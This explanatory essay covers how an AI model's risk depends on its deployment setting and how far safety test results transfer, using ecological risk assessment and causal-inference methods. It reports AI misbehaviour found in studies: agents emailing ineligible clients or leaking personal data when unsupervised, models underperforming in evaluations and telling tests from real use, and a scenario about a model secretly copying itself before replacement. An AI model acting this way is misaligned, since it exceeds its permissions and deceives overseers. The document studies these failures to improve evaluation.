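# How deployment context changes AI risk and how far safety evaluations carry over

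## How can the same AI model be safe in one setting and risky in another?

The deployment context of an AI model is everything outside the model that affects how it behaves in use or the harm it can do: its users and what they type, its instructions and tools, the people who check its work, what is at stake, and how often it runs. Developers and outside testers usually gather safety evidence in one setting, often before release. Hospitals, banks and schools then rely on that evidence in settings the testers never saw. Transfer means using a result from one setting (the source setting) to draw a conclusion about another (the target setting). Ecologists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because regulators have to judge risks to rivers and fields from laboratory tests on a few species.

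An AI model is a program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. An AI system is what people use, and it combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window or a link to a company's database. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of general-purpose AI that over 100 experts helped to produce. One model can be part of thousands of systems. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds, may be identical in all of them while almost everything else differs.

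A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves harmfully or could do so, and how often. Some evaluations test capabilities, or what a model can do if someone pushes it, such as breaking into a computer network. Others test propensities, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it flatters users or invents facts. The result is often a misbehaviour rate, such as inventing a fact in 10 of 100,000 replies. That rate describes the model's behaviour with the prompts, instructions and tools used in the test.

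### What changes from one setting to the next

The same answer can suit one user and harm another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) put general health and money questions to three leading models, and a fourth model scored the replies for safety on a seven-point scale. It scored each reply once without any information about the user and once with a user profile written by a health or finance professional. Without the profile, the replies scored about 5, "safe". For highly vulnerable users, who had several problems at once such as debt, illness and isolation, the same replies scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe". For the least vulnerable users, they scored 5 or 6. The researchers did not check the judge model against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

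Real users also word their requests differently than testers do and write in other languages, a difference that researchers call distribution shift. Bengio and colleagues report that harmful requests can get past a model's safeguards when they are written in a language rare in the training data or phrased in the past tense. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to each prompt, as a vulnerable user might, but the gap between blind and informed scores did not fully close.

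The instructions a deploying firm writes for a model can also change its risk. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a small Hong Kong asset management firm that uses an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, to email clients. A simulated manager pressed six times for more recipients, without naming a group that was off limits. The agent wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when they said only that it helped with client communications and reporting. In one of those 13 runs, it reached 220 people when 14 were eligible. (The abstract gives 2 of 15 instead of 4, which matches a milder version with three messages.)

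The firm's records also affected which condition the agent dropped from its searches. With one set of records, it dropped the investor-status condition and kept the consent condition. With another set, where dropping investor status would have added few names, it dropped consent in all 15 runs. These results come from one invented firm and mostly one model, so the exact counts mean little elsewhere, but the difference between 4 and 13 is hard to attribute to chance.

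A model's tools and permissions determine what its errors can affect. A model that only writes text does harm when a reader acts on what it wrote. The same model can do harm without a reader acting if it runs in a scaffold (software that splits up tasks, supplies tools and passes results between calls) that lets it send payments or edit files. Permissions also tend to grow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a deployment may gain tools or duties after its evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete.

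Human oversight catches errors, and its absence may also change what the model does. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) took records of AI agents at work, cut each one off at a risky moment, altered one feature of the situation and asked 20 models for the next step. Of 86 cases where a model had acted safely in the original version, 45 became unsafe when nobody could review the action before it took effect. In one scenario, models that had not sent customers' personal data outside the company did so once the user had authorised sharing in advance and become unavailable. Just over half is a large share, even though some of the 45 may be cases where the model behaved as before but nobody could now stop it, and the AI judges that labelled the actions agreed with human raters on safety only 79% of the time.

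Oversight can weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. According to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University said at a workshop that he expected people to watch an AI system less closely as it became more accurate.

Stakes and number of uses affect risk in simpler ways. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) illustrates stakes with a robot that spills water, which can have different consequences in a laboratory and in the home of someone who needs assistance. It illustrates number of uses with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A bad driver endangers the people near one car, but a fault in shared software is in every car. A system that misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 replies and gives 10 million replies a day misbehaves about 100 times a day. Risk also depends on how many people a single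 action affects. When Shang and colleagues increased that number, 14 of 78 safe cases became unsafe.

Some of these changes affect how often the model misbehaves, while others affect only how much harm each failure causes. A tester who measures only the rate of misbehavior will miss the second kind.

### Hazard, exposure and the fish in the river

Ecologists distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1998) defines ecological risk assessment as evaluating how likely it is that exposure to a chemical or other stressor is harming living things or will harm them. *Environmental Risk Assessment of Chemicals* (2018), from the Society of Environmental Toxicology and Chemistry, explains the terms using a fish. Hazard is a chemical's inherent capacity to cause harm, which a laboratory can measure by finding the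 concentration at which fish have fewer young. Exposure is how much of the chemical a fish meets in the water where it lives, and how often. Risk is the probability and amount of harm, and it depends on both hazard and exposure, so a very toxic chemical in a sealed drum poses almost no risk to a trout.

So nobody can work out the risk in a river from the laboratory result alone. Assessors also need to know how much of the chemical reaches the river, how fast it breaks down and which organisms are exposed to it, since the river's shellfish may be more sensitive than the laboratory's minnows. EPA also tells them to ask whether animals are likely to avoid the chemical, whether the timing and route of exposure match those in the test, and whether earlier exposure has changed the animals' sensitivity. Where data are missing, ecologists often divide the tested safe level by an uncertainty factor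 to allow for what the test did not cover.

Most of this applies to AI. The hazard is a misbehaviour rate or a dangerous capability, the exposure is made up of the number of uses, permissions and gaps in oversight, and users and bystanders take the place of the fish. The comparison is weakest for the hazard. Toxicity varies somewhat with conditions, but a model's behaviour can also change with things that don't affect a chemical, such as whether a supervisor is present. A new setting may therefore require measuring the hazard again as well as the exposure.

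### One misbehaviour rate, two jobs

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, quote a formula from Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety that puts these pieces together:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

Here h is a kind of harmful event, P(h) is its probability, and the sum is over all kinds. One kind is the model stating an invented fact as true. Suppose this happens in 10 of every 100,000 outputs, both when the model is a homework chatbot and when it is an agent that can change medical records. All numbers in the table are hypothetical.

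| | Homework chatbot | Medical-records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate | 10 per 100,000 | 10 per 100,000 |
| Uses per month | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors per month | 100 | 10 |
| Share that nobody catches in time | 50% | 20% |
| Uncaught errors per month | 50 | 2 |
| Average harm per uncaught error | $5 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $250 | $100,000 |

The harm figure combines severity and vulnerability, since a patient can die if an allergy is missing from their record, while a student loses a mark for a wrong date in an essay. The agent runs a tenth as often as the chatbot and is checked more closely, but its expected harm is still 400 times as high in total and 4,000 times as high per use. To bring the agent's expected harm down to the chatbot's $250 by improving the model alone, developers would have to cut the rate to 1 in 4 million, which a test with a few thousand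 prompts could not confirm.

If the hospital drops its review step, nobody catches the model's misbehaviour, and expected harm rises fivefold to $500,000. If the model also misbehaves twice as often without review, expected harm reaches $1 million. The formula captures this second increase only if someone measures the rate of misbehaviour again. Flehmig and colleagues similarly object that the formula leaves out how well the AI, its operators and their organisation work together. They propose an extra multiplier of up to 2 to account for this, but leave open how to calculate it.

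### Does safety belong to the model or to the system in use?

It seems odd to call a model itself safe when the expected harm from the same model can differ 400-fold. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University took this view in their newsletter essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their best example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant harmful software. A phishing email is an ordinary email except for the harmful linked page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners.

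Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented.

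Researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute argue that context matters beyond misuse. They want risk assessment to be sociotechnical, meaning that it covers the people and organisations around the software as well. They draw a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system afterwards, but a broken levee was only one cause of the deaths. Depleted public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed, and a better levee does not fix those problems.

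On the opposing view, some dangers go wherever the model goes. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen has that ability in a test laboratory, in a chatbot and on a user's own computer. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The case is stronger for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and much of their use is unmonitored. Work on the model itself can also reduce risk in every setting. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some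 safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its context.

The ecologists' distinction between hazard and risk resolves much of this dispute. A dangerous capability is a hazard that comes largely from the model, though tools can add to it, while risk depends on the whole system in use. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that testing a model alone cannot show that a particular use is safe. But the other side is also right that developers often cannot know how a model will be used when they decide whether to release it, and that a bad enough capability result is reason to act anyway. The 2024 essay looks weakest on biology, where it argued that the information is readily available online and that the laboratory work is the hard part. Laboratory work may still be the main barrier, which Bengio and colleagues call difficult to assess, but the developers'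 own tests no longer support much confidence that it is.

A finding that a model can do something dangerous also carries over to other settings better than a finding that it can't. One demonstration establishes the capability, whereas a model may fail a test only because the testers lacked the right prompts or tools.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". One reason they give is that many benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a fixed set of tasks, do not measure what they are meant to. A model can often reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Models can also perform below their ability in an evaluation, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

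Good scores can mislead even when the benchmark is sound, because a model's behaviour depends on who is using it and how. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice and supporting conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. AI systems also have too many possible uses for any team to test every way they might fail.

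Tests often seem to overstate how useful an AI system will be, because real tasks are messier than benchmark questions. They can also understate its dangers, because some appear only when real people use it.

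## What must two settings share for a safety result to carry over?

Most differences between two settings don't matter, but anyone applying a test result from one to the other has to work out which ones do. A finding's external validity is the degree to which it holds for other people, tasks and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials comparing people who work with and without AI, recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a hospital whose configuration nobody has studied.

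Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers mostly list threats (reasons a result might not hold elsewhere) and rarely state the assumptions under which it would hold. They suspect this is because researchers look prudent when they cite threats but invite criticism when they state an assumption.

### Inputs, responses and harm

A safety result can fail to carry over because the mix of inputs has changed. A chemical may do more harm in a river than in laboratory tanks if the river has a larger share of a sensitive species, even if each species reacts to the chemical the same way in both. Similarly, a chatbot may have a larger share of users in distress than its tests included.

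A safety result can also fail to carry over because the system responds differently to the same input. A fish already weakened by heat may die at a concentration of a pollutant that it would have survived in the laboratory. A model may refuse a request in a chat window but carry it out when it has tools.

Sometimes the responses are the same in both settings and only the harm differs, as with the homework chatbot and the medical-records agent. Similarly, the death of 100 minnows matters more in the only pond where the species survives than in a lake with millions of them.

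If z stands for a kind of use, such as a casual chat, then

Expected harm per use = Σ p(z) × r(z) × h(z)

where p(z) is the share of use that is of kind z, r(z) is the misbehaviour rate within that kind, and h(z) is the average harm per misbehaviour. A new mix of inputs changes p, and a tester can correct for it with arithmetic. A change in r calls for new measurements of the model, or a good reason to think that the old ones still apply. For h, more tests of the model are no help, because the missing facts are about the hospital or the pond.

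### Reweighting a test result

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of casual chats and in 2% of chats with distressed users. To predict its overall rate in use, a tester multiplies each kind's rate by that kind's share of real use, p*(z), and adds the results:

Rate in use = Σ r(z) × p*(z)

| | Misbehaviour rate | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chats | 0.1% | 95% | 60% |
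| Chats with distressed users | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall misbehaviour rate | | 0.195% | 0.86% |

The overall rate in the test is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%. In use, it is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%, over four times higher, even though the rate for each kind of user is the same as in the test. The tester can calculate this without a new test by estimating what share of users are in distress.

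A reweighted estimate depends heavily on the cases for which the test had little data. If the test had 10,000 chats, only 500 were with distressed users, and a 2% failure rate means 10 of those went wrong. With so few failures, the true rate for distressed users could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.7%, so the overall rate in use could be between about 0.4% and 1.5%.

Reweighting can't give a precise overall rate when real use includes something the test left out. Suppose 10% of real use is in a language the testers never tried, and the other 90% divides between casual and distressed users as before. The tested kinds of use contribute 0.9 × 0.86%, or about 0.77%, to the overall rate. The rate in the new language is unknown and could be anything from 0% to 100%, so that language adds between 0 and 10 percentage points. The overall rate is therefore between 0.77% and 10.77%, and another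 million test chats of the old kinds would not narrow that range. Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of use in the target setting must also occur in the test.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real-world case of missing overlap. An employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them, so its records can't show how accurately a hiring model would judge the applicants the employer used to turn away. When the evidence leaves a range of possible values, the paper proposes that regulators ask whether the decision is justified throughout that range. In the example, a firm that could tolerate a rate of 12% can go ahead and one that could tolerate only 0.5% should not, but the evidence doesn't settle whether a firm with a limit of 1% should go ahead.

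Hardly anyone would expect a model to misbehave in every chat in a new language. If the tester assumes that the new language is no worse than the worst kind tested, it adds at most 0.2 points, and the overall rate is at most 0.97%. But that limit depends entirely on the assumption, which none of the test data support. Ecologists have the same problem with untested species, and they assume that sensitivity varies among those species much as it does among the tested ones.

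### A bound on error in a new domain

Machine-learning researchers have studied a version of this problem in which a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, moves to new data. An email company might train a spam filter on messages from its current users and then give it to a new user with different mail. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved limits on how much worse the filter can do. Their first result is

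Target error ≤ source error + d + difference in correct answers

Here d is twice the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any set of inputs. The last term is the average difference between the settings in the correct label for the same input. Tian (2024) calls a difference in the inputs covariate shift and a difference in the correct labels posterior drift.

The bound holds for any classifier and any pair of settings, but this generality makes it very loose. In the chat example, suppose that each misbehaviour counts as an error and that the correct answers are the same in both settings. Distressed users make up 5% of the test and 40% of real use, so their share rises by 35 percentage points and the share of other users falls by the same amount, which makes d 70 points. Under the bound, the misbehaviour rate in use can be no higher than 70.195%, while the actual rate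 is 0.86%.

Ben-David and colleagues' main theorem is tighter and, unlike the first, allows an estimate of the distance between settings from unlabelled examples:

Target error ≤ source error + ½ D + λ

Any two classifiers from the family under study disagree at some rate in each setting. D is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair produces. It therefore ignores differences between the settings that could not affect classifiers of this type. Researchers estimate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell which setting each example came from. If it does little better than guessing, the distance is small.

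The term λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve across the two settings. If some users want the newsletters that others report as spam, no single filter suits everyone and λ is large, however similar the emails look. Ben-David and colleagues' result is useful when λ is small, but checking this requires correct labels from the target setting, which users of the theorem lack.

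In Kempermann and colleagues' study, the same AI replies were less safe for vulnerable users, so their safety labels changed with the user. Comparing only the prompts in two settings could miss such a change.

The theorem is also better suited to spam than to rare misbehaviour. The full version has a further term for the error in estimating D from limited samples. Getting that term alone below 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence would take hundreds of millions of examples from each setting, even with the simplest family of classifiers. A chatbot's reply also depends on its instructions, tools and earlier turns, whereas a fixed spam classifier sees only the message. One can count all of these as part of the input, but then the test and real use may have almost no inputs in common, and the bound would give no useful guarantee. The theorem does show what has to be small: the source error,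 the distance between the inputs, and the disagreement about what counts as an error.

### When reweighting is the right correction

Pearl and Bareinboim ask when a causal effect measured in one population applies to another. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the effect in New York is

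P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if everyone there received treatment x. The "do" means that someone imposes the treatment, as in an experiment, so the result doesn't depend on who would have chosen it. The first factor on the right is the result for age group z in the Los Angeles trial, and the second is that group's share of New York's population. The arithmetic is the same as for the chats, with a treatment in place of a model. Pearl and Bareinboim add an account of when this arithmetic gives the wrong answer.

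In their next example, the researchers have recorded language proficiency but not age. Proficiency is correlated with age but has no effect on the treatment's outcome. If New Yorkers are no older than Angelenos and just learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs some correction. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so the researchers can choose the right formula only if they know from other sources why proficiency differs.

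A chatbot tester could easily make this mistake if she can't identify distressed users and sorts chats by time of day instead. Suppose 10% of her test chats take place after midnight, and 30% of those come from distressed users, who are still 5% of users overall. The model is then deployed to night-shift nurses, who hold 60% of their chats after midnight but are no more distressed than the test users. Reweighting the test results by hour predicts a misbehaviour rate of 0.46%. Because the model reacts to distress rather than the time of day, the true rate is still 0.195%.

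A prediction can also go wrong when the treatment changes a factor used to weight the test results. Suppose a warmer tone makes people chat for longer, and long chats go wrong more often. Predicting the warm tone's effect in a new app requires weighting the test results by how long the app's chats would last with that tone, rather than how long they last now. Those lengths may be unknown until someone tries the tone in the app.

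Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such cases with selection diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and a square marks each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a square means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If every mechanism has a square, the trial can't help in working out the effect in the target population. Otherwise, researchers can apply a set of rules called the do-calculus to the diagram to determine whether they can work out the effect from the trial plus observations of the target, and if so by what formula.

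The mathematics is sound, but someone has to decide where to put the squares that mark where the settings may differ, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. For a language model, it is hard to rule out a square on the model's own behaviour. A model that can tell a test from real use would need one, and averaging over more test conversations would not reveal that need.

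### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate because they can't study the target fully. To justify extrapolating, they must show that the target resembles the source in the ways that matter, but if they knew the target that well, they wouldn't need to extrapolate. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), also describes the lazy alternative of assuming that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why not. Under that rule, extrapolation is easier to justify when people know less.

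The circle is a practical problem in cancer testing. Lin, Gold and Freedman (1995), in *Carcinogenicity Tests and Interspecies Concordance*, point out that regulators generally cannot verify predictions from rodents to humans because human data are limited. Scientists can check predictions from one rodent species to another. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, found that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species also does so in a second about 75% of the time. About a quarter of positive results therefore failed to carry over, even though the species were closely related and the experiments were similar. Humans are less closely related to rodents and are usually exposed to much lower doses than the test animals.

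Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows that reweighting has the same circularity. Suppose smaller classes raise test scores by b + g × W, where W is the quality of the teachers. A school district with weaker teachers can put its own lower W into the formula, but this works only if g, the extra benefit from better teachers, is the same there as at the trial site. The surest way to find out is to vary class sizes in the new district, which would answer the original question directly. Sometimes even the direction of an effect changes. Khosrowi imagines extra lessons that help pupils in one place but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them.

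### Steel's way out

Steel's answer is a method he calls comparative process tracing. Scientists trace the mechanism in the source, work out the stages at which the target is likely to differ, and compare only those, so they don't need to know the whole mechanism in the target. It is even better to compare the two at a bottleneck, a late stage through which any effect has to pass. If the cause still produces its usual signs there, then any differences at earlier stages have not blocked it.

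His main case is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould on food. It caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so which did humans resemble? In all three, the first phase of metabolism was similar. In the second phase, mice disarmed the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The product then bound to DNA in rat liver cells, and researchers found the same characteristic mutation in rats and in human cells in a dish. Steel concludes that the rat was the better guide. (Infant mice do get tumours from aflatoxin, so the contrast holds for adult mice at best.)

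The method worked here partly because toxicologists already knew a lot about how animals break down poisons, and so knew where to look. It mainly supports the claim that aflatoxin can cause cancer in people. It is much less useful for estimating how many cases a given dose will cause, and a safety evaluator usually needs that kind of estimate.

Khosrowi's more serious objection is that policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet. In the aflatoxin case, people had been eating the toxin for years, and many of those exposed had liver cancer. The open question was whether the cause was aflatoxin or the hepatitis B virus, which was also common among them. By contrast, policymakers might plan to hand out bed nets against malaria in a region that has never had them. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used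 them for fishing. Researchers can't learn from the region's data what people there will do with the nets, because no one there has one.

Khosrowi thinks partial evidence can still help. Researchers could catch local mosquitoes and test the insecticide on them, and ask residents what they would do with a net. People may misjudge or misreport their future behaviour, but such evidence is better than hoping the two regions are alike.

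A new product can also change the setting it enters. Trott retells Steel's example of a Malaysian village where an irrigation project made two rice harvests a year possible. At first nearly everyone gained. But the second harvest made it more profitable for landowners to rent machines than to hire labourers, so wages fell, and the landowners stopped holding the feasts that had helped them secure workers. Even a perfect description of the village before the project would not have included these changes. Similarly, a safety result that depends on human review could stop holding if reviewers check less carefully because the AI system is usually right.

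Predicting how an unreleased AI model will behave is much more like the bed net case than the aflatoxin case. But evaluators have one large advantage over toxicologists, because they can test the model itself instead of relying on a rat. They can run it on a hospital's old records thousands of times without endangering a patient, much as researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes. These tests cover only part of the chain, because old records can't show how doctors will react to the model's advice.

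Bottlenecks are easier to find outside the model than inside it. If all of an agent's payments go through a software check that rejects anything over $100, a tester who confirms that the check works in both settings can ignore most differences upstream of it when assessing the risk of a single large payment. For harms with no such check, the tester would have to compare what happens inside the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) judge in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that researchers do not yet understand models' internals well enough to evaluate safety rigorously that way.

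### Do language models behave uniformly enough?

Testers who can't see the mechanism behind a system's behaviour have to rely on that behaviour being regular. This works well for many machines. A few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, because it will behave much the same on untested roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young reject this comparison for advanced AI. A language model can do far more things in far more situations, and testers can't simply assume that it will behave similarly from one situation to the next. A few severe lapses are also enough to make a model unsafe, so testers can't dismiss exceptions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that current evidence does not support general claims about a model's safety across situations.

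They mainly criticise tests that describe a scene and ask the model what it would do. In their example, a short prompt tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent in this position would find the news in an email, among messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and project files, and nobody would ask it what it would do. Answers to the prompt are evidence about the agent only if behaviour carries over both to new situations and to a new scaffold.

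There is some direct evidence that safety results from chat often don't carry over to agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests as agents, without any trick to bypass their safeguards. In another cited study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, and it is unclear how large the difference is for models in general.

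They also point to models that change their answers when the wording changes in ways that don't affect the meaning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reweighting only requires a model's misbehaviour rate within each kind of use to stay about the same across settings. A model could be erratic from prompt to prompt and still fail in 2% of chats with distressed users wherever it runs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that averaging can fix tests of this type, because behaviours often differ in kind. But an average is the right measure if the question is how often a defined misbehaviour occurs.

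The findings on agents are more damaging because the rate itself seems to change with the scaffold. Testers can treat the scaffold as part of the kind of use and measure each combination separately, but the combinations multiply quickly. Five languages, ten types of user, six sets of tools and two levels of oversight make 600 combinations. To be 95% confident that a misbehaviour rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without any misbehaviour, so covering every combination would take 1.8 million runs. That is practical for short chats but mostly not for agents that work for hours on realistic tasks, so testers of those agents will have to assume that some combinations behave alike.

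Researchers can at least check those assumptions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest trying a test on models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way, under a variety of scaffolds and situations. If the test misses a bad model when the tools change, its good results for other models shouldn't be carried over to those tools. If it catches the bad models in every setting tried, researchers have some reason to trust it in untried settings, provided the models that pass aren't behaving well only because they recognise the test.

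## How do ecologists judge places they have not tested?

Regulators can't test every species in every river, so, like the testers of AI agents, they have to assume that some untested cases resemble tested ones. Ecologists have written detailed rules for making that assumption. In an invented example, a factory wants to discharge a metal, M, into a river where nobody has studied its effects, and the regulator needs a limit in micrograms per litre (µg/L).

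### Dividing by an uncertainty factor

The cheapest evidence comes from laboratory tests lasting a few days on a fish, an alga and a small crustacean, usually the water flea *Daphnia*. Each test measures the concentration of the chemical that kills or immobilises half the animals, or halves the alga's growth. Suppose these concentrations are 2,000 µg/L for the fish, 500 for the alga and 200 for the water flea. The regulator divides the lowest figure by an uncertainty factor of 1,000 and gets a limit of 0.2 µg/L.

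That factor comes from *Technical Guidance For Deriving Environmental Quality Standards* (2018), which EU countries use to set limits for surface waters. The factors shrink as the data improve:

| Data available | Factor, fresh water | Factor, sea water |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term tests on a fish, a crustacean and an alga | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One long-term test | 100 | 1,000 |
| Long-term tests at two levels of the food chain | 50 | 500 |
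| Long-term tests at three levels of the food chain | 10 | 100 |
| Curve fitted to many species | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5, times 10 if the data include no extra marine groups |
| Field study or artificial ecosystem | Case by case | Rarely available |

Suppose the factory pays for long-term tests on all three kinds of organism. The water flea is again the most sensitive, and its reproduction falls by 10% at 40 µg/L. The regulator now divides 40 by 10, so the limit rises from 0.2 to 4 µg/L. M is as toxic as before, but the limit is higher because the regulator has less uncertainty to allow for.

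Some rules guard against testing the wrong organism. A single long-term test on fish would not qualify M for the factor of 100, because the short tests showed that water fleas are more sensitive. Water fleas may be a poor guide for insecticides that disrupt insects' growth, so the regulator also needs data on insects before using a factor of 10.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gives the same freshwater factors in ECHA's *Dose [Concentration]-Response Regarding Environment* and lists the four gaps they are meant to cover: variation between laboratories, variation in sensitivity within and between species, slow harm that short tests miss, and differences between laboratory and field conditions. Each factor is a single number covering all four gaps, so nobody can tell how much of it accounts for each one. ECHA sets larger factors for the sea because it assumes that the greater diversity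 of marine species brings a wider range of sensitivities. This adjusts for place only crudely, since it treats a coral reef and a cold estuary alike.

Regulators use uncertainty factors more than any other method because they are quick and need little data. But they don't account for differences between rivers. M's limit would be 4 µg/L in both a clear mountain stream and a muddy canal, and the calculation doesn't estimate how many species that concentration would harm. EPA also warns against multiplying chains of factors without good reason. If three factors each cover all but 5% of cases, and the three sources of error are independent, a chemical would need all three in full in only about one in 8,000 cases.

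### Fitting a curve to many species

With more data, the regulator can estimate how sensitivity varies between species instead of allowing for it with a round number. The estimate takes the form of a species sensitivity distribution, a curve showing what share of species a chemical affects at each concentration. *Technical Guidance For Deriving Environmental Quality Standards* requires long-term results for at least 10 species, and preferably more than 15, from at least eight groups that include fish, insects, crustaceans, algae and higher plants.

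Suppose that M starts to have an effect on ten species at 40, 60, 100, 150, 200, 300, 400, 600, 1,000 and 2,000 µg/L, with the water flea lowest and a midge larva highest. Toxicologists usually assume that the logarithms of such values follow a bell curve (a log-normal distribution). They then calculate the HC5, the concentration at which they expect the chemical to affect 5% of species:

log HC5 = m − k × s

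Here m is the mean of the logarithms, s is their standard deviation, and k is a constant that depends on the number of species. It would be 1.645 if the mean and spread were known exactly, and for ten species it is about 1.70. For M, using logarithms to base 10,

log HC5 = 2.402 − 1.70 × 0.538 = 1.487

so the HC5 is about 31 µg/L. The regulator divides this by a further factor of 5, or less if the evidence is unusually good, to allow for whatever the curve leaves out. That gives M a limit of about 6 µg/L.

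Data on ten species give only a rough estimate of the tail of the curve. The 90% confidence interval for M's HC5 runs from about 7 to 70 µg/L. The HC5 can also fall when no species has become more sensitive. If the midge larva could tolerate 20,000 µg/L instead of 2,000, the curve would widen and the HC5 would fall from 31 to 16 µg/L. Regulators therefore check how well the curve fits. When a chemical is especially toxic to one group, as weedkillers are to plants, they can fit the curve to that group alone if they have data on ten species from it.

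The curve accounts for differences between species, including untested ones, but not for differences between the laboratory and the river or for the ways species depend on each other. If M wipes out the mayflies that trout feed on, the trout will decline too, even at a concentration that does them no direct harm.

### Do the tested species stand for the river?

One of the two large assumptions behind a limit based on the HC5 is that protecting 95% of species protects the ecosystem. According to *Guidance for the derivation of environmental risk limits* (2025), from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, Dutch regulators defined a maximum permissible concentration as one that protects at least 95% of species and thereby the ecosystem's function. This assumption is reasonable if species can stand in for one another, but weak if the other 5% includes a species that many others depend on. At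 the HC5, though, 5% of species usually begin to show effects rather than die out. ECHA says the choice of 5% was pragmatic.

Other regulators have chosen very different percentages for soil. Checkai, Van Genderen and colleagues (2014) report in *Deriving site-specific clean-up criteria to protect ecological receptors (plants and soil invertebrates)* that Australia bases its limits on the concentration affecting 1% of species in pristine areas, 20% in residential areas and 40% on industrial land. Toxicity tests can't show which percentage is right, because that depends on how much damage people will accept in each place.

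The other assumption is that the tested species are a random sample of the species in the river. *Species Sensitivity Distributions Revisited* (Forbes and Calow, 2002) argues that they almost never are. Assessors take whatever results they find in databases, often mixing freshwater and marine species. In one study, researchers used a single curve to compare a chemical's risks in Puget Sound, Narragansett Bay and Lake Erie. Because the curve was the same everywhere, the comparison could show only where concentrations were higher, not whether the local species were more vulnerable.

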